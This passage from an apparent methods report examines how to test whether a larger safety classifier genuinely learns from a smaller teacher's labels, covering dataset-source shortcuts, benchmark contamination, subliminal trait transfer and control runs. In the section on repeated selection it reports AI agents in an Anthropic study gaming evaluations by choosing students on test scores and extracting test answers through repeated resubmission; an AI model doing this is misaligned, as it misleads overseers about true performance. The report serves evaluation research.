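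A developer can avoid the problem by training the teacher on one dataset and testing the student on another that different people labelled under the same policy. If only one dataset is available, the base model should at least receive the annotators' written guidelines and a few labelled examples. Otherwise it may score low only because it doesn't know their rules.

### Source and style as substitutes for harm

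Safety benchmarks often combine harmful prompts from one source with harmless texts from another. Suppose all the harmful texts come from a collection of jailbreaks, all the harmless ones are office emails, and the teacher correctly labels a random 80% of each. A student that can tell emails from jailbreaks will learn the majority label for each source and so classify every test item correctly. If the ceiling is also 100%, the student's PGR is 1, although it has learned nothing about harm.

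The same averaging that lets a student correct random mistakes can also teach it to rely on the wrong feature, in this case the source of each example. A larger model may also be better at recognising sources, so this shortcut can produce the pattern expected from weak-to-strong generalisation.

Fomin's data shows how easily this can happen. He had 17 datasets after merging two similar ones, and six of them were entirely malicious and five entirely harmless. A classifier trained to identify a text's dataset was right 96.6% of the time. The malicious-prompt classifier based on Llama 3.1 8B had a ROC AUC of 0.996 when training and test texts came from the same datasets, and 0.912 when the test texts came from a dataset not used in training.

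To find the features responsible, Fomin removed each dataset in turn, retrained the classifier and compared each feature's weight with its original value:

retention = the lowest value, over all removed datasets, of (weight without the dataset ÷ weight with all datasets).

A feature whose weight falls from 2.0 to 0.2 when the emails are removed has a retention of 0.1, so it was probably detecting emails. Across models, 28% to 44% of the most important features depended on particular datasets in this way.

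Balancing the labels within each dataset is sensible but probably not enough. On datasets that contained both kinds of prompt, the gap was still 12.5 points, and neither reweighting the examples nor training the classifier to ignore the source closed it. Part of the gap may come from genuine difficulty, because a new dataset can contain unfamiliar attacks as well as an unfamiliar style.

The AI agents in Anthropic's study found a similar shortcut without being told to look for one. For the programming task, Wen and colleagues had collected solutions from many language models so that no single model's style would dominate. The agents grouped the solutions by the model that seemed to have written them, then worked out which groups contained more correct solutions. On the mathematics task, they found that the most common answer to a problem was often right.

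These shortcuts also worked on the study's second test set, which contained different problems. Testing on harder problems does not reveal a shortcut if those problems share the pattern it relies on. Wen and colleagues recommend testing on entirely new datasets.

Generated moderation data can create the same shortcut when one label has more machine-written text than the other. The developer should have the same model write or rewrite texts with both labels, then check whether a simple classifier can still identify the source. The final test should use whole datasets that neither teacher nor student trained on.

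### What the larger model read in pretraining

The larger student model may have seen the benchmark during pretraining, since public safety datasets often appear online with their labels. The teacher's labels might then do little more than indicate which benchmark's memorised labels the student should reproduce. Larger models generally memorise more, so contamination can widen the gap between student and teacher even if both were trained on the same web pages.

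Developers rarely publish their pretraining data, which makes this difficult to check. Researchers can search the pretraining text of open models such as Pythia and OLMo. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026) presents a tool that can search trillions of words and also finds passages with similar but not identical wording. It lists 36 benchmark questions that only this looser search flagged, and a manual check confirmed that many were contaminated. For closed models, the best option is to test on prompts written after the model's training data was collected.

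Even if no test item had appeared online, the student's pretraining data would still include examples of people performing and judging similar tasks. Burns and colleagues call this *pretraining leakage*, and it is one of the two weaknesses in the oversight analogy described earlier. They think it very likely that GPT-4's pretraining data contained questions like those in SciQ, a set of simple science questions. In moderation, the equivalents would be forum rules, moderators' explanations and arguments about whether a post went too far. Burns and colleagues also suspect that pretraining leakage helps prompting more than fine-tuning, which would raise the base score more than the student's.

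One experiment used photographs instead of text to test whether a student that has never seen human labels can beat its teacher. The teacher was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. The students were linear probes on DINO models, which learn from images with no category labels.

| Larger model | Teacher | Student | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO ResNet-50 | 56.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% | 0.58 |
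| DINO ViT-B/8 | 56.6% | 64.2% | 74.9% | 0.42 |

Both students clearly outperformed AlexNet, so weak-to-strong gains do not require labels in pretraining. But people had chosen the photographs in the ImageNet benchmark as examples of its categories, so some human judgement remained in the data.

The theory in Yao and colleagues' 2026 study of pretraining snapshots supports the same conclusion. In their mathematical model, pretraining uses only unlabelled data, whose main direction of variation partly matches the concept the student must later learn. With this partial match, the student can beat its teacher, up to a limit set by the teacher's bias, while a large model without it fails even with correct labels. The result applies to simplified data and one family of difficult concepts. Their experiments with real language models cannot isolate the cause, because later snapshots were trained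 on more human judgements and more of every other kind of text.

A platform should not credit the teacher with competence that the student acquired in pretraining. The student's gains are likely to be smaller on harms that people first wrote about after pretraining ended. A developer can check this by scoring the student separately on older and newer kinds of scam or slang.

### Test labels from the teacher or a related model

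Human labels are expensive, so researchers may have the teacher label the test set too. The student's score then measures how often it agrees with the teacher. Suppose the teacher is right on 80% of texts and the student agrees with it on 90%. The student would score 90%, but its true accuracy could be anywhere from 70%, if all its disagreements are mistakes, to 90%, if they are all corrections. In the latter case, the student would lose ten points for correcting half of the teacher's errors, while the teacher itself would score 100%.

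The distillation recipe avoids this because its test labels did not come from the teacher. Llama Guard 3 8B labelled about 97,000 training prompts for smaller students, with no more than 0.5 billion parameters. The 6,361 test prompts had labels from other sources, which da Cruz Filho and colleagues converted to their own seven categories. They explain that they could not have measured the gap between teacher and students if the teacher had labelled the test set.

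The teacher was chosen partly by its score on the test set, and the converted labels were not checked against human judgement. The 600 harmless test prompts also came from sources that supplied training data. The best student wrongly flagged 3.8% of those prompts, compared with 4.8% for its teacher, but the confidence intervals overlap, and the student may have benefited from training on data from the same sources.

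Using a different model to label the test set helps only if that model is independent enough. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured how strongly AI judges favour students trained on texts from a related model, though it studied chatbot replies rather than moderation. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each wrote answers to 30,000 prompts, and separate copies of a student model learned from each set. The same three models then judged the students' replies in pairs.

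Li and colleagues' leakage score compares a student's win rate under its own teacher with the average of its win rates under that teacher and a rival judge. If the student wins 60% of the time under its teacher and 40% under the rival, the average is 50%, and 60% is 20% higher than that. The score is this excess averaged over the two students. The figures below are for Mistral 7B students and include judges related to the writer in other ways.

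| Relation between the judge and the model that wrote the training texts | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Writer had trained on the judge's outputs | 19.3–22.3% |
| Same series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo | 8.9% |
| Same company, older series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.8% |

The effect was not universal, and the score was close to zero for students of GPT-4o and Llama 3.3. Where the effect did occur, style explained much of it. The judges could not reliably recognise their own students' replies, but a small trained classifier identified which of three students had written a reply 82.4% of the time. In a repeat with a newer Gemini judge, rewriting the replies to remove stylistic habits cut the score for the GPT–Gemini pair from 17.5% to 9.0%.

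A safety classifier returns a verdict, so there is no writing style for a judge to favour. The more relevant risk is that the test labeller and the teacher make the same mistakes, and the student gets credit for copying them. In Li and colleagues' experiment closest to this case, the larger models chose between existing replies instead of writing new ones, and the leakage score fell to 5.2%.

Choosing a labeller from another company reduces the risk, but Goel and colleagues found that accurate models from different developers also tend to make similar mistakes. People should label at least the test items on which teacher and student disagree, plus a random sample of those on which they agree, because checking only the disagreements would miss mistakes that both make.

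### Repeated selection on test scores

Training the same model twice with different random seeds, which set details such as the order of the examples, gives slightly different scores. Suppose 20 students are equally good, and their scores vary by chance around 80% with a standard deviation of one point. The best of the 20 will score about 81.9% on average. If the teacher scores 80% and the ceiling is 85%, reporting only that student's score gives a PGR of 0.37. Its advantage would disappear on a fresh test set. This problem is worse for rare kinds of harm, because chance affects scores more when a category has only 50 test texts.

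Apicella and colleagues call this evaluation bias instead of leakage, since no test information enters training. But in one extreme case, one of Anthropic's agents trained students with many seeds, used the one with the best test score to train the next generation, and repeated the process. The test answers therefore influenced training through the choice of model, even though the agent never saw them.

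The agents also extracted some answers directly. They changed a single prediction and resubmitted, and if the score rose, the new answer was right. They did this for the five test items they were least certain about. Limiting the number of submissions helped only when the limit was very strict, at around ten over hundreds of hours of work.

Human researchers can also leak information about the test labels into their method, though more slowly than an automated system, by keeping whichever changes improve the test score. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that they checked their methods against correct labels many times. As a safeguard, they held out both GPT-4, their largest model, and about half of the language tasks throughout the project. A moderation team can choose seeds, thresholds and stopping points on a separate validation set, then use the test set once. It should report the average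 over all seeds, and it should not let an automated system query the test labels.

### Traits passed through unrelated data

All the routes so far involve test items, labels or visible cues. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a teacher can also pass on a trait through data that seems to have nothing to do with it, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the basic experiment:

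1. Researchers prompt a teacher to be obsessed with cats.
2. The teacher continues sequences of numbers, with no mention of cats.
3. A student trains on the numbers.
4. The researchers ask the student about its favourite animal, and it sometimes names cats.

The effect appeared in models from the GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 families and in Qwen2.5-7B. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) confirmed it for Qwen, although the size of the effect differed for some animals.

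Cloud and colleagues found that the effect largely depended on the teacher and student having the same base model. Their explanation is that when two models start with the same weights, training one on the other's outputs makes it more like the other overall, not only on the subject of the data. This would largely rule out the effect in weak-to-strong training, where the models differ in size.

Research in 2026 has weakened that condition. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained small language models, the students, on number sequences from teachers that preferred a particular animal. Control students trained on numbers from a teacher without the preference. The researchers counted how often a student preferred the animal more strongly than every control did.

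| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median rise in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different size (160 and 410 million parameters) | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Different family (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

The effect therefore doesn't require a shared base model, but sharing one makes it much stronger. The medians cover only the runs that beat every control, so the typical effect between different models is smaller still. A larger experiment in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) found a similar difference. After training on a million number sequences from a Qwen model with a preference for cats, a student with the same base model named cats in 57–80% of its answers, while a Llama student named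 them in only a few percent.

Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones drawn at the same frequencies. This preserved 40–92% of the effect in Pythia models and 5–36% in OLMo models. The Pythia students were therefore learning largely from which numbers the teacher produced most often. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) proposes that the rest of the effect depends on how each model represents the trait internally, which would explain why it transfers poorly to a different model.

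Skills can also pass between models in this way, and they affect test scores more than a preference for cats does. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher learned to count letters and then answered unrelated prompts. A student with the same base model trained on those answers, and in the most successful set-up its letter-counting accuracy reached 59.8%, over 30 points above the base model. A student from a different model family, Nemotron, did not improve.

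None of these experiments involved a safety classifier. Harm labels also give the student far less information about its teacher than whole texts do, so the risk is probably greatest when the teacher writes the training data. If the teacher had trained on a benchmark, its texts might improve the student's score on that benchmark without containing anything like a test item, and a search for duplicates would not reveal this. Choosing a teacher and student from different model families would reduce the risk, but students have picked up preferences from teachers in other families when the training data was ordinary prose, which is what a moderation teacher would write.

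## Control runs and measurements that isolate transfer

Even without leakage, a student may outperform its teacher for reasons unrelated to the teacher's labels. The larger student model may have been able to do the task before training, or any fine-tuning on moderation texts might have helped it just as much. Its score can also rise because training moved the threshold. Testing each explanation requires a separate training run or measurement.

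### The experiment

Suppose a platform has a small moderation model, a larger pretrained model, a written policy and 20,000 unlabelled texts. Reviewers have labelled separate validation and test sets under the current policy. The main run fine-tunes the larger model on the small model's labels for the 20,000 texts, and each control run changes one part of that setup.

| Run | What changes | Rival explanation it tests |
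|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | The larger model gets the policy and a well-tuned prompt, but no training | It could already do the task |
| Own labels | The prompted larger model labels the texts | Its own labels would have helped as much as the teacher's |
| Shuffled labels | Each text gets the teacher's label for another text | The student learned only the answer format and how often to flag |
| Correct labels | Reviewers label the same texts | The texts or the training method limit the score, not the teacher's labels |
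| Teacher from another family | A teacher with a different base model replaces the first | The gain depends on something hidden that teacher and student share |
| Relabelled texts | A second teacher labels texts that the first one wrote or selected | The gain comes from the texts, not the labels |

All the trained runs should use the same number of training steps and the same stopping rule. For the learning rate, it is fairer to give every run the same small search on the validation set than to fix one value for all of them. *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?* (Martin and Roger, 2026) found that classifier performance depended heavily on the learning rate and that the best value differed between training sets, so a fixed rate could favour one run by accident.

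The method for reading a score from the model should also stay the same. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) scored texts in two ways with the same weights. Asking the model for a verdict gave an average area under the precision–recall curve of 0.889 on five benchmarks, while comparing how well the labels "safe" and "unsafe" explained the text gave 0.916. Using a different scoring method for the student than for its base model could therefore account for a gain of almost three points.

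### What the larger model can do without a teacher

Any later training looks good when compared with a careless prompt. For their prompting baseline, Wen and colleagues used a prompt that Anthropic had already optimised heavily for its pretrained models. A platform should likewise tune its prompt on the validation set, and can include a few correctly labelled examples in it.

Examples labelled by the teacher belong in a separate run, because their labels already carry information from the teacher. Burns and colleagues tried prompts with five such examples. For their largest models, these prompts matched or beat ordinary fine-tuning on weak labels, although fine-tuning with the confidence loss generally did better. A platform with a very capable larger model might therefore get much of the benefit of a teacher without training anything.

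The own-label run is the most informative control. The prompted larger model estimates the probability that each of the 20,000 texts is harmful, and a fresh copy of the model trains on those probabilities. The run uses nothing from the teacher, but the score can still improve because training averages out the model's inconsistent answers to similar texts.

This improvement can be large. Martin and Roger let a model reason at length before labelling a dataset, then trained it to give the same verdicts immediately. After five rounds of labelling and training, the model approached the score of one trained on correct labels. If a smaller teacher had been involved, the model's PGR would have been close to 1, which would have looked like nearly perfect transfer. If a platform could afford to let its larger model reason while labelling, the own-label run should include that reasoning, since that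 is the real alternative to using the teacher.

Some weak-to-strong methods rely heavily on the student's own knowledge. One method from Anthropic's automated search, with a PGR of 0.93 on chat preferences, first looks without labels for a direction in the student's activations that separates better replies from worse ones. It then uses the teacher's labels to determine which end of the direction means "better", to help weight the training examples, and as targets for one pass of training. The last stage, which also uses no labels, rewards the student for confident answers that stay consistent when the two replies swap places. PGR does not measure how much of the final score came from the teacher.

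*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) describes a method that deliberately combines the student's own labels with weak labels. It uses the student's own labels for questions a separate model predicts the student can answer, and weak labels for the rest. Here too, measuring what the weak labels added requires a control run trained only on the student's own labels.

If the student ties with the own-label run, the teacher's labels may still have been informative, because they may contain the same information as the larger model's own labels. But a platform that already has the larger model would gain nothing useful from the teacher unless the teacher's labels were much cheaper.

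### Practice on a different task

Martin and Roger also tested whether learning one classification task improves another. They trained Qwen3 models to recognise chats in which a user wants help with a cyber attack, then asked them to spot AI agents that took dangerous actions nobody had requested. Without training on any agent transcripts, the models improved 75% as much as they would have from training on transcripts directly.

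The most closely related task transferred best, but even film reviews helped on one test. After learning to separate positive reviews from negative ones, a model became surprisingly good at detecting when another model was secretly solving a maths problem while answering a biology question. Martin and Roger attribute part of this to the untrained model's very poor calibration (its probabilities did not match how often it was right). But the metric depends only on the order in which the model ranks the texts, and scores that are all too high or all too low would not change that order, so training on reviews must also have improved the ranking.

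These models did not learn from a smaller teacher's labels, so this is not weak-to-strong training. But a student trained on weak labels might improve for the same reason, since it also gets practice at comparing a text with written criteria and answering in one word. The shuffled-label run cannot test this explanation, because random labels give no useful practice.

Further control runs can test whether the student learned anything specific to the policy from the teacher's labels. If the policy concerns self-harm, the platform can train one copy of the larger model on correct labels for film reviews and another on correct labels for fraud. If either copy matches the student on the self-harm test, the student learned little that was specific to self-harm from the teacher's labels. A student trained on a mix of weak labels and a public safety dataset also needs a comparison with a model trained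 on the public dataset alone, because the public data may account for some of the improvement. In Martin and Roger's experiments, adding cyber chats to the agent transcripts still helped when the chats outnumbered the transcripts by 14 to 1.

### Shuffled labels and matched mistakes

Shuffling the labels keeps the texts, the answer format and the share of harmful labels the same, but breaks the link between each text and its label. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) reports a clean result from this control. Small classifiers sorted language models' activations into three classes, and were right 69–91% of the time with real labels and 33.2% of the time with shuffled ones, about what guessing would give.

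Those classifiers started with no knowledge of the task. A pretrained model may keep much of its ability after brief training on shuffled labels and lose it after longer training, so its score could fall anywhere between chance and the base score. Beating the shuffled-label run is therefore only weak evidence of transfer. The run is mainly useful for detecting a problem, since if it matches the student, the labels did not matter.

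Shuffling the teacher's labels within groups is a stricter test than shuffling them across the whole dataset. Suppose the teacher flags 60% of texts from a jailbreak collection and 2% of office emails. Shuffling within each source preserves that difference, which a full shuffle would remove. If the student performs almost as well when trained on labels shuffled within sources, it has probably learned to recognise sources instead of harm. The developer can also shuffle within bands of text length or within languages.

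*Post-Training Leaves Behavioral Shadows on Unrelated Decisions* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar set of controls in an experiment on coding ability. The teacher was a copy of Qwen2.5-1.5B with extra training on code. It answered 5,664 prompts unrelated to code, each a choice between two ordinary words that the original model was almost equally likely to choose. A student made by training the original model on those choices solved 51.2% of the problems in HumanEval+, a programming test.

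| What the control student trained on | Control's score | Student's lead in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled words, with word counts and difficulty held fixed | 45.9% | 5.3 (1.2 to 9.6) |
| Shuffled choices between the two words | 46.2% | 5.0 (0.9 to 9.3) |
| The original model's own choices | 46.7% | 4.6 (0.9 to 8.5) |

The first two controls show that the gain depended on which word the teacher chose for which prompt. The third, an own-label run, shows that practice on the prompts did not produce the gain. These results came from one set of prompts and one teacher, so Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment with five new sets of prompts and five new teachers, using three random seeds for each. All 15 students beat their controls, by 4.8 points on average. The teacher and student were the same size here and shared a base model, which makes hidden transfer easier. The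 controls would work equally well for moderation.

Another useful run tests whether the pattern in a teacher's mistakes matters. The developer starts with correct labels, flips some at random until they contain as many missed harms and as many false alarms as the teacher's labels, and trains a student on them. If this student does much better than the one trained on the real weak labels, the pattern in the teacher's mistakes is harming the student more than the same number of random mistakes would.

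Burns and colleagues ran a version of this on science questions, giving the teacher a subset of the student's features so that the student could reproduce the teacher's mistakes exactly. The student then hardly improved on its teacher. When they instead flipped labels at random to match the teacher's accuracy, the student was far more accurate than its labels. In a related test, they put all the mistakes on the longest texts, and students picked up those mistakes much faster than they picked up a real teacher's. A platform that finds a gap of this kind should look for recognisable groups of mistakes and relabel those first.

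### Correct labels and second teachers

The correct-label run provides the ceiling, and it should use the same texts as the main run. Reviewing all 20,000 texts would be expensive, so a platform can instead review a random 2,000 and repeat the weak-label run on them. Both students then train on the same amount of data.

A method that selects its training texts needs more than one ceiling run, meaning a run that trains the student on correct labels. Uzunoğlu and colleagues found that, in some settings, students trained on trusted weak labels matched or beat students trained on correct labels. One reason may be that their filter changed the mix of examples, as in chess, where it favoured easier puzzles. Training with correct labels on both the selected texts and a random sample of equal size would separate the effect of selection from that of label quality, because any difference between those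 two runs comes from the selection.

If the gain persists with a teacher from another model family, hidden traits become a less likely explanation. The two teachers should have similar accuracy in each policy category, because otherwise a lower student score might only mean that the second teacher was worse.

If the teacher writes the texts, a more direct control is to use texts written by its earlier version. In the letter-counting experiment from *Beyond Owls*, a second student trained on answers to the same 11,000 prompts written by the teacher's base model, which had no letter-counting training. That student scored 26.6%, no better than before training, so the other student's gain came from what the teacher had learned. For moderation, the equivalent is to have the small model write one set of texts before its moderation training and another afterwards.

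A platform with two teachers, A and B, can also separate the effect of the texts from that of the labels. Each teacher writes one set of texts and labels both sets. The student's scores below are invented.

| | Labelled by A | Labelled by B |
|---|---|---|
| Texts written by A | 84% | 83% |
| Texts written by B | 79% | 78% |

Changing the writer lowers the student's score by five points here and changing the labeller lowers it by one, so A's advantage lies almost entirely in its texts. If B's labels on A's texts had instead produced a better student than A's own labels did, the likely explanation would be that many of A's texts did not fit their intended labels.

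### A worked experiment

Suppose a platform tests five models on 1,000 prompts, with all numbers invented. The teacher labels 200 of the prompts wrongly (the teacher-error subset) and 800 correctly. The last two columns show results for these two groups.

| Model | Correct overall | Correct where the teacher is wrong | Correct where the teacher is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, with a tuned prompt | 780 | 96 of 200 | 684 of 800 |
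| Teacher | 800 | 0 of 200 | 800 of 800 |
| Own-label run | 840 | 100 of 200 | 740 of 800 |
| Student | 850 | 90 of 200 | 760 of 800 |
| Ceiling | 900 | 130 of 200 | 770 of 800 |

The student scores seven points above its base model. The larger model's own labels account for six of those points, and the teacher's labels add one. The student's PGR of 0.5, or halfway to the ceiling, therefore overstates the effect of the teacher's labels. By the same formula, the own-label run would have a PGR of 0.4, although it never used the teacher.

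The last two columns show where that point comes from. Compared with the own-label run, the student is right on 20 more prompts where the teacher is right and on 10 fewer where the teacher is wrong. It seems to have learned some of what the teacher gets right, along with some of its mistakes. There is no sign that weak labels made the larger model better at correcting the teacher.

When there are only two labels, any mistake a model makes on the teacher-error subset is also the teacher's mistake. The student shares 110 of the teacher's 200 mistakes, or 55%, but the own-label run shares 100 and used no weak labels, so only the extra ten are evidence of copying. If the classifier also names a category of harm, two models can be wrong in different ways on the same example, and the developer has to count shared mistakes separately.

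Accuracy on the teacher-error subset means little unless it is compared with the student's accuracy on the same prompts before training. A student that is right 78% of the time, and whose mistakes are unrelated to the teacher's, would get about 156 of 200 such prompts right before any training.

Reviewers' labelling mistakes also tend to collect among the prompts the teacher appears to get wrong. If 3% of the 1,000 test labels are wrong, up to 30 of the teacher's 200 apparent mistakes could be correct answers. A second reviewer should check those 200 prompts, mixed with 200 others, without seeing any model's verdict.

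#### The paired test

Both models answered the same prompts, so the comparison depends only on the prompts where exactly one of them is right. Suppose the student alone is right on 35 and the own-label run alone on 25. If the two were equally good, each of these 60 prompts would be equally likely to favour either model. McNemar's test measures how far the result is from an even split:

z = (35 − 25) ÷ √(35 + 25) = 10 ÷ 7.75 ≈ 1.3.

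The usual threshold for z is 1.96. Two equally good models would produce a gap at least this large about one time in five, so the platform cannot claim that the teacher's labels helped. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about −0.5 to 2.5 points, so the result doesn't show that the labels were useless either.

The evidence that the student outperforms its teacher is much stronger. Only the student is right on 90 prompts and only the teacher on 40, which gives z = 50 ÷ √130 ≈ 4.4. If a report included only this comparison, its claim that the student beat its teacher would be correct, but readers might wrongly conclude that the teacher's labels caused the lead.

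A larger test set of about 4,700 prompts would give an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of one point, if the two models kept disagreeing at the same rate. Differences on rare harms are harder to detect because a test of recall uses only the harmful texts. If there were 100 of these, and the student caught eight that the own-label run missed but missed three that the own-label run caught, z would be only 1.5.

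McNemar's test compares two particular trained models, so training with another random seed might reverse the result. The platform should train each version several times. It can then bootstrap an interval for the difference by repeatedly sampling the results with replacement and recalculating the difference each time. Zhang and colleagues resampled both seeds and test problems, so their intervals reflect variation from both. For moderation data, paraphrases of the same prompt should be sampled as a group because they are not independent.

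### Separating better judgement from a moved threshold

The classifier from the first section flagged 120 of 1,000 prompts and caught 80 of the 100 harmful ones. The invented figures below show the same model at four thresholds.

| Threshold | Harmful prompts flagged | Acceptable prompts flagged | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 90 | 110 | 45% | 90% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 80 | 40 | 67% | 80% | 73% |
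| 0.7 | 74 | 10 | 88% | 74% | 80% |
| 0.9 | 50 | 2 | 96% | 50% | 66% |

Moving the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 raises F1 by more than seven points without changing the model. A student whose training slightly lowered all its scores would show the same improvement at a fixed threshold of 0.5.

One guard can have a higher F1 than another at a fixed threshold and still be worse at ranking prompts. On ToxicChat, Lek and colleagues measured an area under the precision–recall curve of 87.8 for the smallest Qwen3Guard and 84.5 for their own LLaDA-Guard, so Qwen3Guard was better at ranking harmful prompts above acceptable ones. At a threshold of 0.5, however, Qwen3Guard's F1 was 64.4 and LLaDA-Guard's was 77.6. If Qwen3Guard were the base model and LLaDA-Guard its student, F1 would show a gain of 13 points even though the ranking had become worse.

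A lower false-positive rate can mislead in the same way. da Cruz Filho and colleagues removed one component at a time from their training method for a small classifier. Without the extra weight on rare categories, the false-positive rate fell from 16.7% to 9.0%, but recall on harmful prompts also fell, from 48.7% to 26.0%, because the classifier flagged fewer prompts overall.

Recall at a fixed false-positive rate avoids both problems:

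1. Set aside acceptable texts from ordinary traffic that no run has used for training or tuning.
2. For each run, find the threshold that flags 1% of them.
3. Apply that threshold to the test set, then report recall and the false-positive rate that results.

The first step needs many texts. With 1,000, the threshold depends on about ten false alarms, and chance could easily add or remove six. With 10,000, it depends on about a hundred, so chance has a smaller relative effect. The texts must also be acceptable ones. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues kept a threshold of 0.5 for every model because their development set contained only harmful prompts. Tuning on it would have lowered the thresholds with no penalty for false alarms.

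The prompt-only run needs its threshold tuned in the same way. If a better threshold raised the base model in the worked experiment from 78% to 82%, four points of the student's seven-point gain would have required no training.

A threshold-free score, such as ROC AUC, shows whether the ranking itself has improved. But ROC AUC weights all false-positive rates equally, and rates below 1% are only a hundredth of the range, so it can rise while nothing changes at the rates a platform could tolerate. For strong classifiers, Martin and Roger therefore use *logAUC*, which covers false-positive rates from 0.1% to 10% on a logarithmic scale, so that the range from 0.1% to 1% counts as much as the range from 1% to 10%. The area under the precision–recall curve also reflects how rare harmful texts are, but random guessing gets a score equal to their share of the test set, so scores are comparable only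 between models tested on the same texts.

### New sources and unseen policies

A student that relied on the style of its training sources should lose its lead over the own-label run when both are tested on a dataset from a different source, labelled under the same policy. This lead is again the figure to compare, since both may score lower simply because the new dataset is harder.

An unseen policy is a separate test, and it applies only to classifiers that take the policy as input. Martin and Roger found two ways in which training on one classification task can make such a model worse at following a new prompt:

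- *Overflowing* means applying the rule too broadly. After training on cyber attacks, a model asked only about cyber attacks also began to flag chemical harm and misinformation.
- *Sticking* means continuing to apply the old rule. When asked "Is the user French?", a trained model went on answering yes for harmful cyber chats, although it had answered correctly before training.

Sticking appeared when the new question came with texts like those used in training, but not when the texts were very different. A test that changes both the policy and the texts can therefore miss it. A platform should keep its usual posts, change the rule, and look only at posts whose correct label changes. If the old policy allowed fasting tips and the new one bans them, a student that still allows them is following the teacher's labels instead of the new policy. The platform should also run this test on the student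 from the own-label run. If that student fails too, the likely cause is training on a single policy, regardless of who supplied the labels.

Martin and Roger largely corrected both faults by training the model afterwards on general instructions, which slightly reduced its accuracy on the original task. Mixing the two kinds of data worked less well. Each classification example trained the model on only one token, while the average instruction example contained about 4,000, so the classification training had little influence.

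### Reporting checklist

- Raw scores for the base model, teacher, own-label run, student and ceiling, with PGR beside them.
- The prompt used for the base model, and how much tuning each run received.
- The number of seeds, with the average and spread of their scores.
- The student's lead over the own-label run, with an interval and the number of prompts that only one of them got right.
- Every run's accuracy where the teacher is right and where it is wrong.
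- Recall at a stated false-positive rate, the number of acceptable texts used to set the threshold, and one threshold-free score.
- Results on a source that no run trained on and, for classifiers that read the policy, on posts whose correct label changes under a new one.
- Who labelled the test set, and how the developer checked for leakage.
- Each model's verdict on every test item, so that other researchers can repeat the paired test.

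## What studies of safety classifiers have found

Guard models usually learn from human labels or from larger models. The pilot study by Ye and colleagues appears to be the only published experiment in which a larger safety classifier learned from a smaller one's labels. Other studies examine parts of the question, such as how well guard models tolerate wrong labels and whether larger ones perform better.

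### GPT-2 small teaches GPT-2 medium

Ye and colleagues took 6,421 unsafe prompts from two collections, AdvBench and S-Eval. The collections contained too few safe prompts, so the researchers collected 5,047 from ChatGPT, requesting 100 at a time. They trained GPT-2 small on correct labels, then used it to label prompts for training GPT-2 medium, which is about three times its size. Each model trained for up to three epochs, with early stopping. The researchers measured accuracy at telling unsafe prompts from safe ones.

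| Source of the weak labels | Teacher | Student | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One teacher | 0.725 | 0.750 | 0.863 | 0.181 |
| Several teachers that vote | 0.731 | 0.754 | 0.863 | 0.174 |

If the test set had the same mix of prompts as the whole dataset, flagging every prompt would score 0.56, so all the models learned something. The result narrowly supports the claim that the student beats its teacher, but not the claim that the student nears the ceiling, which is 11 points higher. The claim that the student beats its base model is untested because the base model's score is missing.

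Out of 1,000 prompts, the teacher would get 275 wrong and the student 250, or about 9% fewer. Ye and colleagues don't report the number of test prompts or how much the results varied between random seeds, so chance could explain some of this difference. If the test set had 1,000 prompts and only one model was right on 150 of them, a paired test would give z = 25 ÷ √150 ≈ 2.0, just above the usual significance threshold of 1.96. If there were 250 such prompts, z would be about 1.6, below the threshold.

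Ye and colleagues also show a few individual cases, in which the teacher and student both recognised the safe prompts and missed the same unsafe one. The shared mistake is consistent with the student copying its teacher, but a single case is weak evidence.

#### Why voting raised the score and lowered PGR

For the second row of the table, Ye and colleagues trained several teachers, each on a different random sample of the training data, and combined their labels by majority vote or by averaging their probabilities. The combined labels were slightly better, and so was the student trained on them.

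PGR fell because the teacher gained 0.006 and the student only 0.004. The student's lead therefore shrank by 8%, from 0.025 to 0.023, while the distance from teacher to ceiling shrank by only 4%, from 0.138 to 0.132. An operator would still prefer the second student because it is more accurate. The drop in PGR is also tiny, since a student score of 0.755 instead of 0.754 would have kept it at 0.18.

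One likely reason the student gains less is that voting mainly removes mistakes that differ between teachers, many of which a student would average out anyway. Voting doesn't remove the mistakes that all the teachers share.

#### Prompts that may give away their source

ChatGPT wrote all the safe prompts in response to the same request, while the unsafe ones came from other sources, so a classifier could score well by recognising ChatGPT's style. The request was for safe and useful prompts, so ChatGPT is unlikely to have written borderline ones, such as a history student's question about chlorine gas.

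The scores don't show how much the models relied on this shortcut. Fomin's classifier could nearly always identify a text's source dataset, so a ceiling of 0.863 looks low for two groups of prompts with such different origins. GPT-2 medium may not have learned the shortcut, or the test may have been harder than the description suggests. Testing the same models on safe prompts written by real users would help show how much they relied on it.

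### A misprinted result on toxic text

Ye and colleagues ran a second experiment in which the models wrote text instead of classifying it. GPT-1 and GPT-2 models continued sentences from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of 100,000 sentence openings from the web, and the automatic tool Perspective API scored the continuations for toxicity. The average toxicity score was 0.259 for the weak model, 0.222 for the student and 0.200 for the ceiling model.

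The paper prints a PGR of 0.373 for this experiment, but its own formula gives

(0.222 − 0.259) ÷ (0.200 − 0.259) = 0.037 ÷ 0.059 ≈ 0.63.

The printed figure equals 0.022 ÷ 0.059, which is the share of the gap that the student did not close. The student closed nearly two-thirds of the gap, so the corrected result is stronger than the printed one.

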